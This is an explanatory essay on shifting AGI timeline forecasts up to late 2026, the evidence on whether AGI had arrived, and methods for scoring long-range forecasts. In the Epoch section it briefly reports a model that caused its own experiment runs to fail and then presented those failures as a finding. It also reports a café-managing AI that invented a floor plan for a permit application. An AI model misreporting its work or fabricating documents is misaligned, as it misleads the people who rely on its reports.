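Models trained on mathematics and code became much better at both, but they could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. Many people had hoped the training would also make them good at this kind of messier work, where answers are hard to check. A senior employee at one AI company told 80,000 Hours that he had moved his own dates later because he now thought this possible route to very rapid progress was closed.

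Another concern was the amount of computation required. The philosopher Toby Ord analysed the published results and concluded that much of the improvement came from giving models more time to think. 80,000 Hours put the share at more than two-thirds. Developers could easily increase thinking time from almost nothing to a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips to multiply it by ten or a hundred again for ordinary use. The training was also inefficient. A model might produce hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only that its final answer was wrong, not which step caused the error. Ord estimated that each unit of computation taught the model perhaps a millionth as much as it had when models learned to predict text.

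Others worried that models don't learn on the job. In June 2025 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued on his Dwarkesh Podcast site that it is hard to get ordinary human-like labour out of models because they soon stop getting better at a job, whereas a new employee improves over the first few months.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, moved his forecast later. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

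Greenblatt did this even though time horizons had been growing about 50% faster than their historical rate. At the start of the year, he had thought it plausible that much more reinforcement learning would produce a sharp jump, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. This made the very fast scenarios less likely, so he cut his probability for the early date much more than for the later one.

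He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. At that rate, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about five hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, although the margin of error extended down to five.

Some other arguments for later dates also weakened quickly. Wiblin presented the 80,000 Hours account in January, and by July he had partly withdrawn the argument about cost. Redwood Research had found that using AI for METR's tasks cost around 3% as much as paying a person to do them, even as the tasks grew longer. Models were reasoning for longer largely because people were giving them bigger tasks. Epoch AI had also pointed out that the price of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. On one reasoning test, the cost per question fell from $4,500 to $11 in about a year.

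### Agents and automated research

Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AI agents were "slop" and would take another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Tens of thousands of other programmers were similarly impressed by Claude Opus 4.5, which could finish sizeable projects with little supervision.

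This surprised people who had thought useful agents would need a new ability, such as learning on the job. Wiblin found no progress on any of the supposed obstacles. He thinks more data, computing power and reinforcement learning simply made errors rarer, until people found it quicker to delegate a well-specified task than to do it themselves.

A calculation shows why that could feel sudden. Suppose a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. At 99.9%, the figure rises to about 690 steps. These numbers are illustrative, since real agents can repair some of their mistakes. Still, a modest gain in reliability can make an agent worth using for the first time. Forecasters who took agents' sudden usefulness as a sign that the underlying technology was accelerating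 may have overreacted.

Revenue was harder to dismiss as a change of mood. Some sceptics had accepted that AI did well in demonstrations but doubted that it was very useful. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion, and Wiblin estimates that the company charged more than twice what it cost to answer each request. Customers had also bid up the rent on 2022 AI chips by 50% since December, even though the world's supply of AI computing was tripling every year. This demand shows that people found AI valuable, but not that it could do whole jobs.

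In July Wiblin moved his own dates about a year earlier. He now thought fully automated AI research would start to look plausible in 2028, rather than in 2029 or 2030 as he had thought in January. He was still cautious about Anthropic's evidence that its models were speeding up its research. For example, the company had reported that Mythos proposed a better research direction than its staff 64% of the time, but this figure came from cases chosen because the staff thought they had gone wrong. When the staff thought they had chosen well, Mythos did better only 20% of the time.

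Two of Wiblin's reasons for caution held for only a few months. He thought the jump in Anthropic's results with Mythos was probably a one-off effect of training a much larger model, but said that another acceleration would be a big deal. In November, METR's estimate for Anthropic pointed to a sustained acceleration. Wiblin was also a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics, but by October it had solved hundreds of open problems.

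These developments also led Patel (2026) to expect superintelligence sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he recalls that earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away, and says he now expects it by 2030. AI had advanced fastest in fields where it could check its answers, and he argues that AI research is similar enough to those fields for AI to advance quickly there too.

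In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains his old objection that current models lack basic learning abilities and can't automate all office work. But he has changed his view of how much AI has to be able to do before it can speed up its own development. Cotra's reasoning had changed in much the same way in 2022.

The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its forecast earlier. Its members forecast when AI will be "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI. Their combined estimate had been 2028 to 2050, with 2031 as the median of the members' individual medians. By November 2026 the group's date was about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026).

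### Causes other than evidence

New people answering the LessWrong surveys could explain part of the shift to earlier dates in their results. That can't explain why Cotra, Kokotajlo, Patel and Wiblin each changed their own forecasts. But these four are not a random sample, because someone who changes their mind dramatically is more likely to write about it than someone who still expects AGI in 2050. Only surveys that return to the same people, as the LEAP panel does, can measure how common such changes are.

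**Easier definitions.** Dates could move earlier because the definitions got easier, which researchers can check for when a question's wording stays fixed. The AI Impacts date for HLMI fell between 2022 and 2023 with the same wording. Respondents might have begun to read the words less strictly, which researchers can't detect from the survey. But the forecasts of 2027 or 2028 are for a harder target than the Oxford poll's, so the dates would presumably have moved even further if the definition had stayed the same.

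Forecasters clearly influence one another. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, is unusually open about this. He was already moving his forecast earlier when he heard an interview with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which he says added "further fuel". In that interview, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year. Patel had worked on an essay of his own with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027.

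Deferring to someone better informed can be sensible, but it is a mistake to count the resulting forecasts as independent. The AI Futures Project and Patel published their new dates within eight days of METR's report on Anthropic, and both relied on it. An error in that report would affect both forecasts, and those of anyone who deferred to them.

Published dates can't show whether forecasters copied each other or responded separately to the same evidence, because either would make them change their forecasts at the same time. The reversal of 2025 is a better clue, because the capabilities index kept rising at its new, faster rate while opinion swung from excitement to gloom and back. At least some of the movement therefore probably came from mood. 80,000 Hours thinks that opinion overshot in both directions. Mowshowitz suspects that many of the people who changed their forecasts in November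 2026 were catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier, and that some then went too far.

Not all experts moved to early dates. In spring 2026, after the excitement over coding agents had begun, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast among experts on the LEAP panel was still 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century.

AI companies benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, matching or exceeding the abilities of Nobel prize winners in most disciplines. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says this was the only official AGI timeline from an AI company that he knew of, and explains why he was sceptical.

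However, company leaders were not far off over the following 18 months. Todd estimates that what they predicted would take six months usually took six to 18, while most other forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. Incentives also can't directly explain why Metaculus users and academics moved their forecasts earlier, since most of them have no AI product to sell. An indirect effect is harder to rule out, because companies decide which results outsiders see, and METR's November estimate depends on one company's internal data. If all the respondents to a forecasting survey have read the same biased evidence, their answers can't reveal the bias.

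### The case for later dates

Several prominent researchers have argued that current methods lack something AGI needs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A person can learn a skill from a few examples and apply it in unfamiliar circumstances, while a model may need vast numbers of examples and still fail when the task changes. Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have long made related objections.

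Critics have often identified real weaknesses in AI but overestimated how many tasks it could not do until those weaknesses were fixed. LeCun wrongly predicted that models trained only on text would not learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it. In July 2025, when the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", but AI made that progress within 15 months. Karpathy expected useful agents to take a decade, but they arrived about two months later, at least for programming. By January 2026, when 80,000 Hours described their views, both LeCun and Marcus had moved to estimates of around ten years for AI that could replace a human worker.

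The weakness still shows in work that is hard to check. In 2026 the company Andon Labs put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged an electricity supply, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. These mistakes, and the shop AI's neglect of long-term strategy, are better evidence of the weakness than the financial loss, because many human owners also lose money on new cafés.

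A plausible reason for this pattern is that reinforcement learning works best when a model can make thousands of attempts and a computer can mark them immediately. A manager may wait months to see the result of a decision, and even then can't be sure what caused it. Present methods may be enough if skill at programming and mathematics carries over to such work. Otherwise, AI could become superhuman at programming while remaining poor at management. Models are improving at messy tasks, but Wiblin knows of no test that can show whether the gap between their performance on messy and tidy tasks is narrowing.

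Ege Erdil, one of the best-known researchers with later dates, gives a median of 2040 for full automation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that he still sees around a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, compared with more than 50% for Kokotajlo. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, an online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Nobody can score these predictions yet, but if they fail, that would suggest even he was too optimistic about the near future.

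Progress may also slow if AGI doesn't arrive soon. Companies have expanded AI quickly partly by taking chips, electricity and skilled staff from other uses. 80,000 Hours expects that by about 2032 there will be little left to take, and that a single training run could cost $1 trillion or more. After that, AI developers would have to wait for new chip factories or find ways to do more with the chips they had.

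## Whether AGI had arrived by December 2026

By December 2026, AI had met one loose definition of AGI, but not most of the definitions that forecasters had predicted dates for. It could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but it still couldn't do most professional work to the standard an employer or client would expect.

The table shows whether AI had met each of eight definitions of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes the newest, which scores an AI from 0% to 100% on the mental abilities that psychologists test in people and counts 100% as AGI.

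| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broad human-level conversation and knowledge | Met | Models can discuss almost any subject |
| Roughly equal to humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming (Kruel's interviews) | Disputed | Superhuman in much of mathematics, but weak at judging research |
| Can replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks (Oxford poll) | Not met | Models still fail much ordinary professional work |
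| Can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human (Müller and Bostrom) | Not met | The same, and robots can't do most manual jobs |
| HLMI | Not met | People still do many tasks better |
| FAOL | Not met | Many occupations need physical skills that robots lack |
| Transformative AI | Not met | Economic growth has not sped up much |
| A score of 100% from Hendrycks and colleagues | Not met | GPT-5 scored 57%, and later models probably still lack long-term memory |

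### Conversation and knowledge

The earliest serious claim that AGI had arrived dates from 2023. Musser recounts that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made it in an essay, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas argues that a program has to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word of a text, and that once it has mastered language, people can ask it to do almost anything.

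The claim has held up on breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 nine points out of ten for general knowledge and full marks for reading and writing. But the claim sets almost no minimum standard of ability. GPT-4, released the same year as the essay, scored only 27% overall, and both models got zero for avoiding made-up answers. None of the polls from 2009 to 2013 asked about a target this easy. The closest was the Turing test in the AGI-09 poll, for which the median forecast was 2040, and people still disagree about whether any model has passed a strict version.

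### Mathematics and software

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI has reached or passed human level at something difficult. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, had been unproved since 1859. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude in about six weeks. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that the statement and the proof were correct, and another group has since rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines.

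On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean-checked proof that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem, are different. The question, which is related to the P versus NP problem, had been open since 1979. OpenAI had already released a Navier–Stokes solution in September and a large set of mathematical results on 6 October. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three of the October manuscripts a day later because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

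People still chose most of the problems and often supplied the first idea. For example, the physicist Nathaniel Craig suggested a strategy for defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points, and OpenAI's Astra then led the detailed proof. AI's contribution is harder to judge when no program can check the answer. A Stanford physicist who also works at OpenAI used Astra to write an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, and VentureBeat reports that other physicists dispute it.

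These results count for less under the broad definitions of AGI than their difficulty suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues had already given GPT-5 full marks for mathematics in 2025, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its score. Mathematician is also only one of the professions that count under Müller and Bostrom's definition. The proofs are better evidence against the view that current methods could never produce original work.

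In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could already complete about half of METR's 12-hour software tasks. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before Astra's release, the newsletter Latent Space tested it on practical work and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

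The early poll forecast most likely to have come true ahead of schedule is the 2035 median from Kruel's interviews, which covered only technical fields. AI clearly meets the standard in mathematics and arguably in programming. Science is the hardest to judge, because much of a scientist's work is choosing what to investigate.

### Work to a professional standard

Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do regularly, such as designing charts and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) grade the results by the criteria they would apply to an employee. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22%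 of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

Hong repeated the test in November with six models, and none met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 came closest with an average of 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor, but not an employee, at analysing a data centre.

The test is somewhat harsher than it looks. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. If Epoch always removes the tasks that AI can do, the test will only contain tasks that AI fails. Epoch's staff are also specialist researchers, whereas Müller and Bostrom asked only about a typical human.

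The Remote Labor Index compares AI with ordinary freelancers on real commissions, such as floor plans, animations and jewellery designs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best agent had managed 2.5% when the index came out less than a year earlier.

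An equally skilled freelancer should score only about 50%, because judges would sometimes prefer the original work, so Fable 5 was far below a typical professional. The result is from July, before Astra and Fable 5.2 came out. If the score had kept growing as fast as it had since the index began, it would have reached roughly 50% by December. That extrapolation is crude, but it means July's result can't show that the latest models fall short. Epoch's November test is better evidence that they do, despite its harsh standard.

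The index also shows that AI's abilities are uneven. Models finish some digital art or coding tasks in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, even when a professional could do so quickly. One such task is enough for AI to fall short of the definition of HLMI. The Oxford definition requires only "virtually all" cognitive tasks, so it allows a few exceptions, but Epoch found problems in everyday work such as planning an experiment.

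Models score even lower on some newer tests. The best model scored 12% on the test in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met every requirement on 3% of a set of multi-week office projects. These scores are weak evidence of whether AI has reached human level unless people try the same tasks. A typical professional would presumably also do badly on a test that ranges from chip design to law.

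### AI research at OpenAI

OpenAI has estimated how often its agents complete research tasks from staff without human help. The Rundown AI reports that the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The kinds of task also changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

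These rates seem low, given that OpenAI's agents can complete some tasks lasting days and that METR had measured a 12-hour time horizon in February. But a colleague's request is usually less precise than METR's tasks, and depends on other people's code. OpenAI's figures may even overstate what the agents can do, because researchers probably don't give an agent tasks they expect it to fail.

Researchers at OpenAI nevertheless value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Interviewees complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic,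 Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading if it completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision.

AI therefore does a growing share of scientific work and has begun to contribute ideas, but it still has worse judgement than the people it works with. Whether this makes it roughly equal to humans at science depends on how much weight judgement gets, so the verdict on Kruel's definition is "disputed".

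### Physical work and the economy

HLMI and FAOL depend on feasibility rather than use, so the lack of robot plumbers in people's homes doesn't settle whether AI has met them. But robots also fail many tests. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot-control tasks. By November the best control program could complete 43% of the tasks at least 80% of the time, up from 25% three months earlier. Robots were still slow, and most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

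Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject, but its figures show robots far from human level. The figures also weaken any claim that AI has met Müller and Bostrom's definition, because even an AI that did every desk job well would struggle to cover "most human professions" if it couldn't nurse, cook or repair things.

General language models now lead the control programs, ranking above every system designed specifically for robots. People who expected physical work to need a separate breakthrough may have been wrong, as were those who expected the same of useful agents.

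Transformative AI is the standard furthest from being met. Cotra's version requires economic growth of about 32% a year, and actual growth has been far lower. Most companies have yet to see a benefit in their accounts. In *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, Linford (2026) reports that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo analyzed 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms and found that their profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker had both stayed flat.

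Companies could benefit from AI without their profit margins rising, because competition can force them to pass savings on to customers. Revenue per worker is a better measure, although lower prices can affect it too. Both figures are much weaker evidence against AGI than against transformative AI, because an AI with human-level abilities could take years to spread, as electricity did.

### The cognitive-ability score

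Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in breadth and skill. They divide human cognition into ten abilities, following a leading psychological theory, and make each worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
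| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

About half of the 43 points GPT-5 missed were for the three kinds of memory. To earn points for storing memories, an AI has to do things like recall the name of someone it met yesterday or the plot of a film it saw last weekend.

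The paper scores only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the verdict on the models of late 2026 is an inference. Those later models would almost certainly score higher on reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for the model on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of abstract puzzles that many people had used to show what AI couldn't do. But a model with no marks for storing memories and full marks for everything else would score only 90%, and Patel was still arguing in 2026 that models lack basic learning abilities.

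Developers could object that an AI can write notes and search them later. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions", which hide a weakness and become slow and expensive when a job depends on weeks of experience. This is a fair criticism of present systems, but a note-taking system that passed every memory test would be hard to exclude. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging AGI claims, notes that the definition also doesn't specify whether an AI may pass by answering prompts or has to act on its own.

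The equal weights are also open to dispute. A commenter on the post by Hong and colleagues cites another method, which penalises uneven abilities and cuts GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%. The lower score makes AGI seem further away, but GPT-5 would have failed under any choice of weights, because 100% requires full marks for every ability.

### Who says AGI is here

OpenAI hedged on whether AGI had arrived when it announced Astra, but according to Latent Space, co-founder Greg Brockman said outright that it had. Three days after the launch, OpenAI wrote in a post on research acceleration that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. An AI that can't yet do a researcher's job doesn't match humans across all cognitive work, so Brockman's claim is consistent with OpenAI's post only if AGI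 is defined as something less than that.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more cautious about Anthropic's best public model, calling it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). This description fits the evidence well, but a forecaster who must answer yes or no would still have to decide whether "almost" is enough.

Two pioneers of AGI research told Musser in September that AGI had not arrived. Ben Goertzel found that Astra did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach argued that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use so much computing power to answer a simple question. According to VentureBeat, Shane Legg moved his long-standing AGI date forward on 25 November, which suggests he too thought AGI was still to come.

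### Has the bar moved?

Legg predicted in 2009 that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it, and some current objections rest on a stricter standard than the old definitions. Goertzel objects that Astra does nothing beyond his own abilities, but an AI that could do everything he can, only faster, would easily pass the Oxford test. His complaint about creativity is more relevant, since the Oxford definition mentions scientific creativity, but the November proofs have weakened it. Bach wants a system that learns and reasons much better than people do while reading far less, although none of the polls from 2009 to 2013 limited how much a machine could read. Goertzel and Bach may not have changed their standards, though, since both worked on AGI long before companies adopted the term.

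Test designers also raise the standard when they replace tests that AI has mastered with harder ones. This helps track progress, but it means that AI will usually score low on the latest tests, however capable it becomes.

Changing standards can't explain the main failures in the table, though. Müller and Bostrom wrote their question in 2012, and AI Impacts has used the same definitions of HLMI and FAOL since 2016. Hendrycks and colleagues published their definition almost a year before Astra. Their co-authors include Gary Marcus and Eric Schmidt, who had disagreed a few months earlier about how quickly AI would advance in mathematics, so sceptics didn't write the definition alone.

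Critics are partly right that companies have lowered the bar for AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Astra doesn't meet that standard if OpenAI's newer agents need help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they get from its researchers. In November, OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

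OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. The profit test is a different kind of test but not an easier one, and OpenAI has not come close to earning that much.

Other companies have set a higher standard. Anthropic's "powerful AI" has to match Nobel prize winners in most disciplines, and Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Someone who uses AGI to mean superintelligence could deny that it had arrived even if a machine met every definition in the table except transformative AI.

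### What arrived early

The evidence supports some narrower claims of early arrival. The Navier–Stokes solution came decades before AI researchers had expected AI to solve such a problem. In the AGI-09 poll, the median date for Nobel-worthy research was 2045. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with a mathematician's help, is probably at that level, so on a generous reading this milestone came about 19 years early.

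The event Kruel asked about may also have happened, nine years before the median forecast of 2035, but only if an AI can equal humans at science while people still make many of the important decisions. None of the events that the Oxford poll, Müller and Bostrom, or AI Impacts asked about had happened by December 2026.

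## How to score the old forecasts

A median is only one point on a forecast's probability curve. The 2011 Oxford poll had a median date of 2050, but its published dates also imply about a 14% chance, or one in seven, that the AI it described would arrive by the start of 2030. If that AI arrived in 2030, 20 years before the median, it would be weak evidence against those odds.

It is more useful to ask how much probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and whether rival forecasters gave it more.

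### The logarithmic rule

Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is ln *p*, where *p* is the probability she gave to what happened. A probability of 100% scores 0, 50% scores −0.69, 10% scores −2.30 and 1% scores −4.61. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by counting every answer of 0% as 1%.

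The rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. Her expected score is

*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, the slope of her expected logarithmic score is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Her expected score is highest at that point, so she can't expect to improve it by exaggerating to get attention or hedging to look safe.

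The difference between two scores shows how much better one forecast did. A difference of 0.69 means that one forecaster gave the outcome twice the probability the other did. If you trusted them equally beforehand, the odds are now two to one in favour of the one who scored better.

Tetlock and colleagues mainly used another measure, the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Forecasters also do best on average under this score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but it hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. Raising the probability given to the right year from 1.3% to 2.0% improves the Brier score only from 0.974 to 0.960.

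### Arrival in 2030

The surveys published only a few points on each curve, so a scorer has to fill in the rest. The simplest way is to spread the probability evenly between the points, treating each date as the start of that year. In the Oxford poll, 40% of the probability lies in the 22 years between 2028 and 2050, which is about 1.8% a year. The table shows how each survey scores if its own version of human-level AI arrives in 2030. The last two columns give the result if nothing has arrived by the start of 2027.

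| Survey | 10% and 50% dates | Chance given to 2030 | Log score | Chance given to no arrival before 2027 | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 2028, 2050 | 1.8% | −4.01 | 91% | −0.10 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2022, 2040 | 2.2% | −3.81 | 79% | −0.24 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2029, 2060 | 1.3% | −4.35 | 93% | −0.07 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 2027, 2047 | 2.0% | −3.91 | 90% | −0.11 |

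The AI Impacts median moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but the newer forecast would score only 0.44 better. Someone who had trusted the two surveys equally would then favour the newer one by about 61% to 39%. A single question about the 2025 mathematics Olympiad produced a gap three times as large. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave the gold-medal result a 2.3% chance and its experts gave it 8.6%, a difference of 1.32 in score.

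If AGI arrived in 2030, Müller and Bostrom's respondents would get the best of the four scores, although they answered a decade before ChatGPT. All four surveys would also do slightly better than a forecaster in 2011 who knew nothing and spread the probability evenly over the next hundred years. That forecaster would have given 2030 a 1% chance and scored −4.61.

A narrower forecast can score much better if it is right, but also much worse if it is wrong. In 2009 Shane Legg put 90% of his probability between 2018 and 2036. Spread evenly, that is 5% a year, so he would score −3.00 if AGI arrived in 2030. But the same spread puts at least 45% on arrival before 2027 and leaves at most 10% for the whole period after 2036, so he would score badly if AGI didn't come until 2040.

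### No arrival by 2027

If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2027, Müller and Bostrom's respondents will score worst, because they gave about a 21% chance that it would. The Oxford respondents gave about a 9% chance. The two groups' scores will differ by only 0.14, because respondents in every survey thought such an early arrival was unlikely.

These interim scores are part of the final ones. Müller and Bostrom's score of −3.81 for an arrival in 2030 is the sum of −0.24 for the years before 2027 and −3.57 for the 2.8% chance their forecast gives to 2030 if there is no arrival before 2027. A scorer can therefore start now and add the rest later without counting anything twice.

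### Limits of the comparison

The four surveys asked about different events, so scoring them all against one date is convenient but inaccurate. A fair scorer would compare each survey's forecast with the date its own event happened.

Spreading the probability evenly also creates sudden jumps. The Oxford dates imply 0.6% a year before 2028 and 1.8% a year after it, so the poll's score would fall from −4.01 to −5.14 if the event arrived in 2027 instead of 2030. Probably no respondent thought the risk would triple from one year to the next. Scoring blocks of five or ten years would reduce this problem.

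A survey's combined forecast can score better than its respondents do on average. Suppose one respondent gives 2030 a 4% chance and another gives it 0.1%. The average of the two is about 2%, which scores −3.9, but their individual scores average −5.1. A good score for the group therefore doesn't mean that its typical member forecast well. Scoring each respondent separately would show whether they did, and anyone can do this for the 2023 survey because Adamczewski published the data with his code.

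### Events without agreed criteria

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found many too vague to check. One, from 1964, was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a program that did well only on IQ tests would count.

Alexander Kruel's question about AI that roughly equals humans in four technical fields has the same weakness. His respondents' dates of 2025 and 2035 imply 4% for each year in between. They score −3.2 if the event happened during 2026 and −0.2 if it hasn't happened by the start of 2027. Choosing between two reasonable readings of "roughly equals" changes the score about seven times as much as the 13-year shift in the AI Impacts survey did.

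Tetlock and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test" for such questions. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words meant. When one of their questions failed, they scored it under the competing interpretations to see whether their conclusions still held. Anyone scoring Kruel's interviews could do the same and publish both results.

Another solution is to name a judge in advance, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. This avoids disputes over the wording, but the forecast is then partly about Bostrom's judgment. The two possible outcomes also affect the scores very differently. AI experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%, so the experts will outscore the superforecasters by 2.2 if Bostrom affirms it, but the superforecasters will win by only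 0.08 if he doesn't.

Even a precise question can become impossible to check. Muehlhauser found old population forecasts for which no reliable figures existed for the right year or age group. AI forecasters nearly had the same problem in 2026, when Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon lay beyond what METR's tasks could reliably measure. Forecasters can guard against this by naming a second measure to use if the first one fails.

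### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it, and to think that others should have seen it coming. Changes in vocabulary make this worse. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* says that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant something like 10 to 20 years, and "long timelines" meant no sign of AGI within 30 years, and possibly no AGI this century. By 2026, a short timeline could mean five years, while many people known for long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Someone who correctly remembers having short timelines in 2015 may therefore have expected AGI as late as 2035.

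People who remember that everyone expected AGI in 2050 are also recalling only the Oxford poll's median and leaving out its 10% date of 2028. Adamczewski recommends never giving the median year alone when summarising a survey. He summarises the 2023 results by saying that full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103.

Scoring individual forecasters requires dated records of their predictions. Legg's 2009 blog post can be scored fairly because it gives a range with odds, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo's 2018 median of about 2070 is known mostly from later accounts. *We need Git for AI Timelines* proposes tracking forecasts with Git, which programmers use to record every change to a file. Each forecaster would keep a public file with a full probability distribution for an agreed event and explain each change. The AI Futures Project already publishes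 reasons for its revisions, but often gives only medians.

### Remembering only the striking forecasts

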